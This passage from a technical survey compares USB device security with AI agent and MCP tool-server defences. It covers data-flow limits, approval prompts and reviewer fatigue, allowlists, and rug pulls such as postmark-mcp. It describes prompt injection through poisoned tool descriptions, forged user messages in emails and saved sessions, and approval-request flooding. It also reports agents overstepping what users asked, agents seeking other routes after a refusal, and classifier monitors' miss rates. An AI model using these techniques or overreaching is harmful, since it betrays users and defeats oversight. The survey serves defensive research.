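Here B is a budget, the set of destinations the data may be sent to. Pass(*t*) is the largest budget that any output of tool *t* may have, and ∩ keeps only the destinations that the sets share. Each step can therefore only remove destinations. If the salary file may not leave the company, neither may any summary or translation of it, no matter how many steps produced it. An exception needs a signed permission that works once, for one specific request.

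ChainCaps runs as an MCP gateway, so neither the agent nor the servers have to change. In tests with five models on 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 25.2–67.8 percent, depending on the model, to 0–4.8 percent. The agents still completed 96 to 100 percent of the harmless tasks, and the checks added a fraction of a millisecond to each call.

These are the best combined figures for any of the designs, but they depend on someone writing a careful manifest for each tool, stating what its data may be used for and what the tool can do. In a separate test, manifests written by experts blocked every attack and allowed every harmless task, while naive ones blocked 27.3 percent of attacks and allowed only half of the harmless tasks. A checklist raised the share of blocked attacks to 90.9 percent, which suggests that ordinary developers could learn to write good manifests.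 Even so, few of the tens of thousands of public servers are likely to get a careful manifest soon.

The order of the agent's actions also matters. In the example, the emails are allowed to go only to the user, while the forecast can also go to the club's page. If the agent posts the forecast first and then reads the emails, both jobs succeed. If it reads the emails first, they are already in the context when the forecast arrives. ChainCaps can't determine which of the two influenced the model's next call, so it blocks the post. It wrongly blocked 45 percent of a set of harder harmless tasks. Resetting the context's budget between tasks reduced this to 20 percent.

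Most of the attacks that still worked went through the command shell. For instance, an agent could write data into a script that ran later, where the gateway couldn't track the data. One way to address this is a shell that tracks information flow itself, as *Flowsh* (2026) proposes.

### Poisoned descriptions still reach the planner

These designs protect much better against hostile results than against hostile tool descriptions, because a planner has to read a tool's description to know when to use the tool. Costa and colleagues explicitly assume that descriptions are trustworthy, and CaMeL's planner relies on them to write its program. IsolateGPT's hub reads the descriptions of all installed apps, and Wu and colleagues assume that an app store has reviewed them.

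FIDES would therefore probably not have stopped Invariant Labs' second attack, in which the description of an addition tool redirected the user's emails. It would treat the altered address as trusted because the planner chose it. By default, FIDES also treats text the user types as public, so the confidentiality rule would allow sending that text to a stranger. The rule would have blocked the email if it had included a confidential file.

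Marking tool descriptions as untrusted would not solve this. The planner reads them at the start of every task, so FIDES would then block every consequential action. Data-flow designs need descriptions that someone other than the server's owner has written or reviewed. ChainCaps depends less on descriptions, because its budgets apply regardless of why the model made a call, but it needs accurate manifests.

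### Coarse labels and lasting permissions

Broad tool permissions, such as the shared folder permissions in Microsoft's Windows preview, cause the same problem as an IOMMU's whole-page access. ChainCaps can limit a permission to a single web address or folder. Without that feature, the share of attacks it blocked fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

Coarse labels, by contrast, usually block too much. One untrusted line can make a whole conversation untrusted, which is why the ordinary agent with checks completed only a fifth of its workplace chat tasks. FIDES labels each field of a result separately, much as a kernel can give each buffer its own page. Both approaches are more precise but require extra work. Blocking too much is safer than sharing too much, but people who can't get their work done may turn the checks off.

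Unneeded access can last much longer in agent systems than in devices. Linux clears a device's expired access within milliseconds, but IsolateGPT lets users give two apps permanent permission to cooperate. ChainCaps' one-use exceptions are closer to an IOMMU that clears each entry immediately, but ChainCaps' reset between tasks is safe only if the restricted data has left the context. An agent that had saved the emails in its notes could later read them back under any looser budget that applied to the notes.

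Labels can also get lost in storage. Li and colleagues put a forged record into a saved session, and all three coding agents accepted it as a message from the user when they resumed the session. An operating system can withdraw a device's access by clearing one entry in a table, but withdrawing a piece of text from a model requires starting a new context without that text or anything the model wrote that was influenced by it.

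### Can any design eliminate prompt injection?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating data from instructions can't fully prevent prompt injection. They give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. That statement contains no instruction to detect, and whether the agent should pay depends on whether it is true. A design that ignores everything in the email will also ignore a genuine approval.

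The proof compares a refund that the department head approved with one whose approval an attacker made up, where nothing the agent can check contradicts the false approval. Because the two cases look identical to the agent, it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore falls for the attack with probability *p* and refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. An agent that pays in 10 percent of such cases falls for 10 percent of the attacks and refuses 90 percent of the genuine requests.

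The proof assumes that such a pair of situations exists, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge depends on what the agent can verify. If the department head signs approvals cryptographically, for example, an attacker can't produce a matching email. The proof therefore doesn't support the "always" in their title. They expect, but don't prove, that unverifiable claims will become more common as agents work with less supervision.

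Their experiments show that current agents are far from this theoretical limit. They tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 150 scenarios where the user had authorised it only to read. When ordinary emails claimed that a reply was permitted, the assistant replied in 0.67 percent of cases. A second model then rewrote the emails repeatedly, using feedback on each attempt and knowledge of the assistant's instructions. The rewritten emails got a reply in 96.7 percent of the scenarios, most often by forging an earlier message from the user. The best of these emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3 percent of cases, without further changes. Filters that look for injected instructions did no better than chance at recognising false claims of authority.

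The proof also applies to data-flow limits. A rule that no email may trigger a payment is a policy with *p* set to zero, so it blocks every real approval along with every forged one. But these limits change how an attacker can succeed. The forged messages worked because they were convincing enough for a model to accept, whereas FIDES classifies text by its source. A forged quotation that arrives in an untrusted email stays untrusted however convincing it is, so FIDES would probably have blocked the replies in this experiment.

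The limits also reduce the harm when an agent is fooled, since confidential data still can't go to someone who isn't allowed to read it. Attacks that closely resemble the user's task can still succeed. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested limits on what an agent may do on a user's behalf and found that 78 percent of the attacks that got through used the same type of action as the legitimate task. Those limits reduced the share of completed tasks by 8.6 percentage points, even with simulated human approval for some of the blocked actions.

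How much the argument matters in practice depends on the agent's job. An agent that pays only invoices matching a signed order will encounter few claims it can't check on its own, but one that answers mail from strangers will encounter them often and can check many of them only by asking the user.

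## Asking the user to approve a connection or an action

Software makers often leave the final decision to the user by showing a prompt before a device connects or an agent acts. The prompt protects the user only if a real person answers it, it describes the request truthfully, the person knows enough to judge the request, and prompts are rare enough that people keep reading them. With peripherals, users often couldn't judge what they were approving, and on some phones a charger could give the approval itself. Agents raise the same problems and ask for approval far more often.

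### Found drives and Thunderbolt docks

Plugging in a USB device is a kind of approval, because the computer usually requires no further confirmation. In *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues tested how readily people give that approval. They left 297 flash drives around a University of Illinois campus in April 2015. The drives held web pages named to look like documents and photos. Opening one loaded an image from the researchers' server, so they could count openings without running code on the finder's computer.

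People took 290 of the drives (98 percent) and opened files on 135 (45 percent). The share they plugged in is between those figures, since a finder could connect a drive without opening a file. The first connection came within six minutes.

People opened files on drives labelled "confidential" about as often as on unlabelled ones. Only a return address seemed to deter them. They opened files on 29 percent of the drives that had one, though that difference could be chance. In a survey of finders, 68 percent said they had connected the drive to find its owner and 18 percent said they were curious. Most had taken no precautions. Some had scanned the drive with antivirus software, which can't read hostile firmware. In an earlier US government test that Tian and colleagues cite, people plugged 60 percent of dropped drives into government computers, and 90 percent of those with an official logo.

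Most of these finders had a decent reason for connecting the drive, but they couldn't infer from it what the drive would do. Many of them would probably have said yes to a prompt asking whether to connect it.

On Windows, Thunderbolt showed a prompt with a new device's name and maker, and let the user refuse it, connect it once or always connect it. The device supplied the name, so a hostile device could report a false one. Even an accurate name helps little. Someone who approves a projector wants to display a picture, and can't learn from the name "projector" that the device may also get direct access to memory.

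Users can't tell what a device will do from the shape of its USB-C plug, because different kinds of device share it. Tian and colleagues describe a USB cable with a radio transmitter hidden in the plastic around its plug. An IOMMU is a better defence here because it limits the device's access to memory regardless of how the user answers the prompt.

### Chargers that approved themselves

In 2011 researchers used public charging terminals at a hacker conference to show that a charger could also take data from a phone, an attack known as juice jacking. Apple and Google responded by having phones ask the user before allowing a data connection. The prompts seemed to work for more than a decade.

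*ChoiceJacking* (Draschbacher, Maar et al., 2025) found that the prompts phones show before allowing a data connection depended on the false assumption that a charger can't enter input while it is setting up that connection. The phone accepted input from the device awaiting approval, so a malicious charger could approve its own request.

The attack reached the user's files on every device the team tested, which came from Apple, Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, Huawei, Oppo, Honor and Vivo. On Oppo and Honor phones it worked even with the screen locked, according to CyberInsider's *Modern smartphones vulnerable to silent ChoiceJacking USB attacks*. The other phones had to be unlocked, so the charger used changes in power draw to pick a moment when the owner was unlikely to notice. heise online's *ChoiceJacking* reported that the prompt was visible for 0.07 seconds in tests.

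Apple's fix in iOS 18.4 requires the user's PIN or biometrics before a USB device can transfer data. That restores the first condition, since a charger can supply neither. Android 15 stopped only some of the attacks, and Tom's Guide's *New ChoiceJacking attack lets hackers steal data from your phone* warned that many Android phones were still vulnerable. All but one of the vendors acknowledged the findings. Draschbacher told heise online that the vendors were slow to act because the fault lay in how phones trust USB devices, and changing that makes phones less convenient.

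The technology writer Adam Engst, quoted in *Juice Jacking Protection Setting Broken in iOS 26* (2025), knew of no reports of juice jacking outside research. Apple lets users choose whether the phone asks about every accessory, asks only about new ones, connects automatically when unlocked, or always connects. Engst found that a bug in iOS 26.0.1 had locked some devices, including two of his own, to the "always connect" setting.

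### What MCP requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has strongly worded rules on consent, but they are mostly not binding. The draft specification overview for the July 2026 revision states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." However, it defines words such as "must" as formal requirements only when they appear in capitals, and this one doesn't. It also states that the protocol "cannot enforce" these principles.

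The released text on tools is more specific. It recommends that host applications ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user a tool's input before sending it to the server. These are only recommendations, so a host application that shows no prompts still complies with the protocol. In Invariant Labs' experiment, Cursor's dialog did not show the full input.

The July revision also changed how a server can ask the user a question during a call. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes the new process. The server replies to the call with a list of questions instead of a result. The client collects the answers and sends the original call again with the answers attached. The server then returns a result or more questions. The database company Supabase plans to use this to confirm the cost of a new project with the user before creating it, and to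 check with the user before running a query that would delete data.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) gives the rules for such questions, several of them binding. The client must show which server is asking and offer a way to decline. A server may not use a form to ask for passwords or payment credentials. It must send the user to a web page for those, and the client must show the page's domain and get the user's consent before opening it.

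However, the server writes the question. It can also suggest default answers, which clients that support defaults should fill in beforehand. A hostile server can therefore make its request as misleading as Conficker's menu entry. The user can see from the client's label which server is asking, but not whether its explanation is true. These questions help prevent misunderstandings between a user and an honest server, but they offer much less protection against a dishonest one.

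An honest server can't detect whether a person answered its question. In the official Ruby library, documented in Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, a developer registers code to handle questions, and the library then uses it to answer them and repeats the call automatically. The server receives the same "accept" whether that code opens a dialog or accepts everything.

### How often people say yes

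The largest published figures on approval come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of the agent's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

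To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session to about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

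Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a language model that decides whether to allow each action) replaces most prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Anthropic later made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were also working in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and they might have been more careful with their own files.

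Users were more alert in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who relied on prompts approved 96 of 238 actions (40.3 percent) that went beyond what they had asked an agent to do.

### How many harmful requests get through

This question can be answered from the two experiments, but not from the 97 percent approval rate, which doesn't show how many of the refused requests were harmful. If people stop 13.6 percent of harmful requests, they stop 136 out of 1,000 and let 864 through. The table gives the results for the other rates.

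| Who decides | Harmful requests stopped | Let through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6 percent | 864 |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | about 17 percent | about 830 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 5 percent | about 950 |
| Participants in the overreach experiment | 59.7 percent | 403 |
| Auto mode, on the testers' commands | 89 percent | 110 |

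The experiments used different actions and different people, so no single factor explains the gap between 403 and 864. Even the lower number is far too high for a prompt to be the only defence.

The classifier isn't safe against a persistent attacker either. If an attacker makes one attempt in each of five sessions, and the classifier has an independent 89 percent chance of stopping each, the attacker has about a 44 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.89⁵).

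Auto mode's advantage also varies with the test. In an earlier evaluation, its classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several models. With auto mode on, none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09 percent even without permission checks, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. OpenAI's automatic reviewer made a bigger difference to GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex coding agent, cutting the attack success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 percent.

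### Fatigue

The drop from 17 to 5 percent suggests that people stop reading prompts as they see more of them. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in code review when it compared earlier and later reviews by each of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Better code from the agents could explain part of this.

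Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that users may keep approving requests as much because they are tired or under pressure to deliver as because they increasingly trust the agent. This is a problem for any product that uses past approvals to decide what it may do without asking, since those approvals don't necessarily reflect the user's preferences.

An agent that asks the user to approve more actions can be less safe, because reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reached this conclusion by modelling reviewer fatigue, without testing real reviewers. In the same paper, people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and they agreed only moderately. A host application therefore can't simply ask about the risky actions, since users will disagree about which those are.

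An attacker can also deliberately tire people by having a compromised agent send repeated approval requests. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten software systems that run agents. They could measure protection against such floods in seven, none of which limited the number of requests within a run.

### What the dialog shows

Even an attentive user can't judge a request from a poor description. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains to run. These reports show how prompts fail, but not how often, because people rarely file a report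 when nothing goes wrong.

The description may also be false. In some designs the agent writes the text that the user reads, so an agent under an attacker's control can describe a harmful action as harmless. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that avoids this by writing the approval prompt directly from the tool call. The gateway stores that call and runs only the stored version, because the action could change after approval in four of the eight systems where they could check this.

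The study tested approval prompts on 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30 percent of attacks when the agent described the action and 98 percent when the gateway did. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study had no human participants. People would probably gain less from the gateway's truthful descriptions because, unlike models, they read less carefully after many prompts. They would still need those descriptions, since nobody can catch an attack that the prompt conceals.

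### Which tool's text prompted the action?

A truthful approval prompt describes what the agent is about to do, but not why. In Invariant Labs' email attack, the prompt would have named the trusted email tool and, at best, shown the wrong address. It would not have mentioned the addition tool whose description caused the call.

The host application can't easily add this information, because the model's call doesn't record which text influenced it. The application could list every server whose text was in the context window, but with a dozen servers attached, that list would be nearly the same for every approval prompt. USB is simpler in this respect, because a computer that displays a prompt about a new keyboard can at least identify which device made the request.

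Users therefore have to judge each action by itself. This works when the action is plainly wrong, such as an email to a stranger, but works badly when the action could be part of either an honest task or an attack. For example, an agent may well need to read a configuration file to fix a login problem, but it would also read that file to steal the passwords in it.

Anthropic's classifier has the same limitation by design. It receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the tool results, so hostile text in a result can't influence it. Anthropic argues that sending passwords to an outside address is wrong whatever prompted it. But the company accepts that when an agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a tool result from one it made up.

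Even after the user refuses a call, the poisoned description that caused it stays in the context window and can influence the next call. Agents also tend to look for another route after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes, so the user may soon face a differently worded request for the same thing.

### When asking is worthwhile

Sometimes only the user can say what a request was meant to allow. When Anthropic looked at the dangerous actions its classifier had missed, it found that in most cases the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, doesn't clearly permit deleting its history, and asking the user whether it does takes a few seconds.

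That is a good reason to ask before an action that is both rare and hard to reverse, such as deleting a database or paying a new supplier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People also seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They probably reject many of those plans over quality, not safety, but the rejections show that users read them. Approving a plan does not protect against hostile text that the agent reads afterwards.

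Composing prompts from the actual call has the strongest experimental support of the possible improvements, although that support comes only from tests on models. The decline among Anthropic's testers supports asking less often, provided that a sandbox or classifier handles the routine actions. Requiring a PIN or fingerprint addresses the weakness behind ChoiceJacking, but it confirms only who answered, so a tired user can still approve a bad request.

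Other ideas have done less well. Kodathala and colleagues found that moving the approval to the user's phone had no measurable benefit over a trustworthy prompt on the same computer. Their gateway limited how many requests an agent could send, but floods of requests still succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time against a simulated human. Among the first 94 participants in the overreach experiment, rules that users wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than prompts did. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should state whether the user can undo an action, to help people decide where to focus their attention, but nobody has yet measured whether this helps.

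## Allowlists and changes made after approval

A company can spare its employees many approval prompts by using an allowlist, which names the devices or servers they may use. The computer refuses everything else. An administrator with time to investigate makes the choice, instead of a user in the middle of a task. How well this works depends on how the computer recognises approved items and whether they change after approval.

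### How Linux and Windows recognise an approved device

USBGuard is a Linux program that controls which USB devices a computer will use. When someone plugs in a device, USBGuard checks the administrator's rules in order and applies the first one that matches. The rule can allow the device, block it until someone authorises it, or remove it from the system until someone plugs it in again. By default, USBGuard blocks any device that no rule matches.

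Ubuntu's manual page for these rules, *usbguard-rules.conf*, lists the attributes a rule can match. The attributes' values come from different sources, and the source determines how easily a hostile device can copy a value.

| Attribute | Source of the value | Can a hostile device copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor and product number | The device | Yes; every unit of a product has the same ones |
| Name and serial number | The device | Yes, if the attacker knows them |
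| Types of interface | The device | Yes, but it then gets only the drivers for those types |
| Hash of the device's attributes and descriptors | USBGuard, from what the device reports | Yes, by copying everything that goes into the hash |
| Physical port | The computer | No; the attacker has to use that port |

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from some content. Changing even one character of the content gives a different hash.

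Windows has similar controls. Microsoft's *Manage Device Installation with Group Policy* describes four kinds of identifier that an administrator can use to allow or block a device. The narrowest identifies a single device on that computer. The second kind is the strings Windows uses to find a driver, which range from an exact model and revision to something as general as "Disk". The other two are the device's setup class, such as printers, and a category for all removable devices.

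A ban normally overrides any permission, so an administrator who bans all removable devices can't make an exception for one approved drive without a separate setting that gives the more specific rule priority. A combined product, such as an all-in-one printer, has separate identifiers for the printer, the scanner and the whole unit. If an administrator overlooks one, the device may fail to install, or it may install despite the ban.

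### When a device reports copied identifiers

Tian and colleagues note that attackers can rewrite a device's descriptor, so an allowlist based on descriptors can admit an impostor. If a company permits one model of flash drive, an attacker can buy that model and copy its identifying numbers onto a hostile device. Serial numbers are harder to copy because the attacker needs the number of a particular approved drive, but anyone who borrows that drive for a minute can read the number.

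USBGuard's hash is the most specific way to identify a device, but it covers only what the device reports about itself, not its firmware. If someone reprograms an approved drive to also act as a keyboard, its hash changes and USBGuard blocks it. But if the drive still reports exactly the same storage interface, the hash matches, even if the drive now alters the files it delivers.

The physical port is a useful second check because the computer determines it. USBGuard's automatically generated rules tie any device without a serial number to its current port. ManKier's *usbguard* explains that this makes the policy harder to bypass because the real device occupies that port most of the time. On some computers, though, port numbers change after a restart, and the rule may then block the real device.

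### Equipment that rarely changes

Device allowlists work best on equipment whose peripherals rarely change, such as a ticket machine or a factory control computer. USBGuard can generate a policy that permits every device currently connected, and the administrator can review it before applying it. An attacker then has to imitate one of a few known devices, often at a particular port. On an office laptop, the same policy would cause a stream of approval requests, because people regularly need to connect unfamiliar projectors and headsets.

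Rules about device classes also work on ordinary computers, and copied identifiers don't defeat them. A one-line USBGuard rule allows devices with a single storage interface and blocks everything else. A hostile drive can report any manufacturer, but the rule blocks it if it registers as a keyboard, much as GoodUSB's check did.

Another rule allows a USB keyboard only if no other USB keyboard is in use, so someone can replace a broken keyboard without asking for help. The rule gives less protection on a laptop whose built-in keyboard doesn't connect through USB, because a hostile device could be the first USB keyboard.

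### Allowlists for tool servers

Companies can now restrict which tool servers their employees' agents use. GitHub offers two ways to do this for its Copilot coding assistant. In the older one, a company sets up its own registry (a catalogue of servers) and configures Copilot to allow only the servers listed there. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* says that this method checks only a server's name or identifier, and that users can bypass it by editing configuration files.

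GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes a stricter method, introduced in August, that lets administrators match a remote server's web address or the exact command that starts a local server. They can also match the label a user gave the server, but GitHub offers this only as a convenience, "not a security control", because users can rename servers. If the policy file is malformed, Copilot blocks the servers.

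Matching by web address improves on USB vendor numbers because the host application uses the address to reach the server, so a server at another address can't pass the check just by claiming to be the approved one. Matching by exact command is less reliable, because the command often names a package without a version and may start whatever the publisher released most recently. Amp, another coding agent, has this gap by design, since its approval applies to a package's name and not to a specific version (*MCP Registry Allowlist*).

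Anthropic lets a company using Claude Code either deploy a fixed set of servers or use allowlists and denylists to filter the servers that users add. A fixed set suits a team that uses the same few tools every day, much as a device allowlist suits a ticket machine.

Reviewing a remote server before approving it can be difficult. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 remote servers and reached 76. Of those, 63 required a login before they would return anything. This protects the servers' users, but an administrator or scanner needs an account to read the tool descriptions. Seven servers allowed open access, and a scan found no poisoned tools in them. The remaining six connections failed.

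### What the public registry records

Anyone can publish a server in the official MCP registry, and host applications can use the registry to find and install it. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected every entry in August 2026, which came to 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records. Each record can include a description of the server, the packages that contain its code, and the addresses of any remote copies. No record includes the server's tool definitions (the names, descriptions and input schemas that it sends to the model), because the registry's format has no place for them.

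A publisher can therefore rewrite every tool description without changing anything in the registry, so an administrator who compares registry records will miss the kind of change that tool poisoning requires.

Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1 percent had changed what they advertised. In 40.6 percent, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description, the destination or something similar changed.

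| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4 percent |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1 percent |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4 percent |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4 percent |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6 percent |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2 percent |

The 40.6 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds. It covers about 3,610 servers, and up to 3,242 of them were counted because someone rewrote the registry description, perhaps only to correct a typo. That description helps people choose a server and is separate from the tool descriptions the model reads.

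The 370 servers that moved to a different host matter more, because they kept their registry names and MCP doesn't notify clients that have already installed them. Most of these moves were probably routine changes of hosting company, and Kraishan doesn't claim that any were malicious, but a takeover would look the same in the registry.

Of the servers that changed at all, at least half did so within a day of their first version. Kraishan's conclusion that a typical review at installation describes a server that has already changed is too strong, because that day starts at first publication, when developers are often correcting early mistakes, and someone may install the server months later.

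### How reliable the security findings are

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for patterns that suggest security weaknesses. The scanner flagged 15.2 percent of the servers, and 11.1 percent had at least one finding in a high-severity category. To check the scanner's accuracy, one person examined 294 of the findings and judged 165 of them (56 percent) to be real.

Precision was 93 percent for dependencies without a fixed version but only 17 percent for command injection, where the scanner usually couldn't determine whether untrusted text would reach a command. After correcting for these errors, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6 percent of the servers have a serious weakness, mostly network access without a login. A single rater assigned all the labels, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have agreed.

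These errors don't affect the counts of changed servers, which come directly from registry records, but they do affect the result that servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that careless development causes both the silent changes and the severe findings. If so, frequent unexplained changes could be an easy-to-check warning sign for an administrator deciding what to allow. Popularity is a poorer guide, because a project's GitHub stars showed almost no correlation with its number of findings.

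The scanner found no tool poisoning. This is mildly reassuring, but the scanner could recover tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. It looked for openly worded instructions, so it would have missed hidden or indirect ones. It would also have missed text that a remote server sends but doesn't publish in its code.

### Approval that stayed with a name

A rug pull is a harmful change to a tool or server after someone has approved it. In 2025, the code editor Cursor had a flaw that made rug pulls easy. Cursor reads a configuration file in each project's folder that lists the project's local tool servers, and it asked for approval the first time a user opened a project with a new server. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) showed that Cursor then recorded only the server's name.

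Programmers usually share a project's files through a repository, so a colleague, or an attacker with a colleague's account, could add a harmless entry and wait for others to approve it. That person could then replace the entry's command while keeping its name. Cursor ran the new command on each colleague's computer without asking for approval again, and did so every time they reopened the project.

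Researchers at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt. The official record, the CVE Program's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), rated the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10 and listed no known exploitation at the time. An attacker needed permission to change the project's files or some other way to write to the user's machine. This limited who could use the flaw, although many people have that permission in a large shared project.

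### One added line in postmark-mcp

Two months later, someone carried out a rug pull on real users. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. An unaffiliated developer copied the code of its tool server and published the copy as postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Postmark confirmed that it had not published its own server there. The first 15 versions of the copy worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled.

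The security company Koi, which found the change, described a tool that people had come to trust over months, but the dates suggest a much shorter period. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September. A publisher can therefore produce fifteen clean versions, which may look like a track record, in two days.

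Koi estimated that 300 organisations were affected and that the developer received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News reported that the package had been downloaded 1,643 times in total, and some of those downloads were probably automated. Nobody has published a count of actual victims.

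The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but copies already installed kept working and sending emails to the developer. An allowlist containing only the package's name would have admitted the malicious version along with the others. The name also gave a false impression of who had made the package, which calls for proof of the publisher's identity, such as a signature.

### A server approved on day 1 that changes on day 30

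Pinning is the usual defence against rug pulls. The host application records exactly what someone approved, usually as a hash, and refuses anything that differs. Suppose a company approves version 1.4 of a weather server on day 1. On day 30 the publisher changes the tool's description to include a false rule about where to send the user's emails, as in Invariant Labs' experiment with the addition tool.

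If the company's list contains only names, the host application finds the weather server on it and passes the new description to the model without warning anyone.

A list of approved versions protects better if the server is local. The company's machines keep running version 1.4, and the new description arrives only if someone approves version 1.5. This depends on the package library preventing publishers from replacing a version after release. Kraishan notes that older libraries adopted this rule after attacks. If the server is remote, its operator can change the description and still report version 1.4.

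The host application can detect changes by hashing the tool list instead of relying on the version number. On day 1, it hashes the names, descriptions and schemas it receives. On day 30, the new list produces a different hash, so the application withholds the changed description from the model until someone has reviewed it. This works for both local and remote servers.

The table compares these lists and adds a hash of the package, which covers a local server's code.

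| Change on day 30 | Names | Versions | Hash of tool list | Hash of package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local server: new description, new version | Allowed | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Local server: new code, same description, new version | Allowed | Stopped | Allowed | Stopped |
| Remote server: new description, same version | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped | No package to check |
| Remote server: new behaviour, same description and version | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | No package to check |

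The second row describes postmark-mcp, where the added line changed what the code did but the description could stay the same, so a company needs both hashes for a local server. Even then, a local program can download more code or text when it starts, so an unchanged package doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour. Pinning also preserves whatever someone approved, so a company that first installed postmark-mcp on 18 September would have pinned the malicious version.

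The application should either hash the whole tool list or hash each tool separately and treat any new tool as unapproved. Otherwise, the publisher could leave the forecast tool unchanged and put the false rule in a new tool's description. Tool lists may also vary with the user's credentials, so one hash may not work for everyone at a company.

### Updates that need a new review

Every legitimate update can also trigger a review. Kraishan's figures allow a rough estimate of this work. The 8,900 servers went through 37,160 version changes in at most eleven months, an average of 4.2 each. A company that had pinned the versions of 50 such servers and wanted to keep them up to date would have had about 209 new versions to review. Reviewing only changes in what the registry advertises would have cut this to at most 93, but would have missed changes to the tools themselves. A few servers with very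 many versions raise these averages (one had published 1,159), so a typical company would probably have less to review.

Most of these reviews would find nothing harmful. Cursor's rule that even an added space needs approval is safe, but it prompts users for trivial edits as well as new commands, and people who see many prompts stop reading them. Keeping a server on its old version avoids the reviews but leaves any security flaws in that version unfixed.

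Showing the reviewer only what changed would help, because a person can judge one new sentence in a tool description far more quickly than a list of 40 tools. Kraishan recommends that the registry record tool definitions, publish machine-readable differences between versions, and require users to consent again when a server moves to a different host. Until the registry does this, host applications can record the approved host and package hash themselves and alert the user if either changes.

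An application could also keep showing the model the approved description while the new one awaits review. This would work if only the wording changed, since the server has no information about which description the model read. But if the new version requires different inputs, calls based on the old description may fail.

### A remote server with an unchanged description

A hash of the tool list can't show what a remote server does with the data it receives. The weather server's operator could leave the description as it was on day 1 but start storing every location users ask about, or add hostile instructions to the forecasts. Neither change would alter the tool list, which doesn't include results, so the hash would still match.

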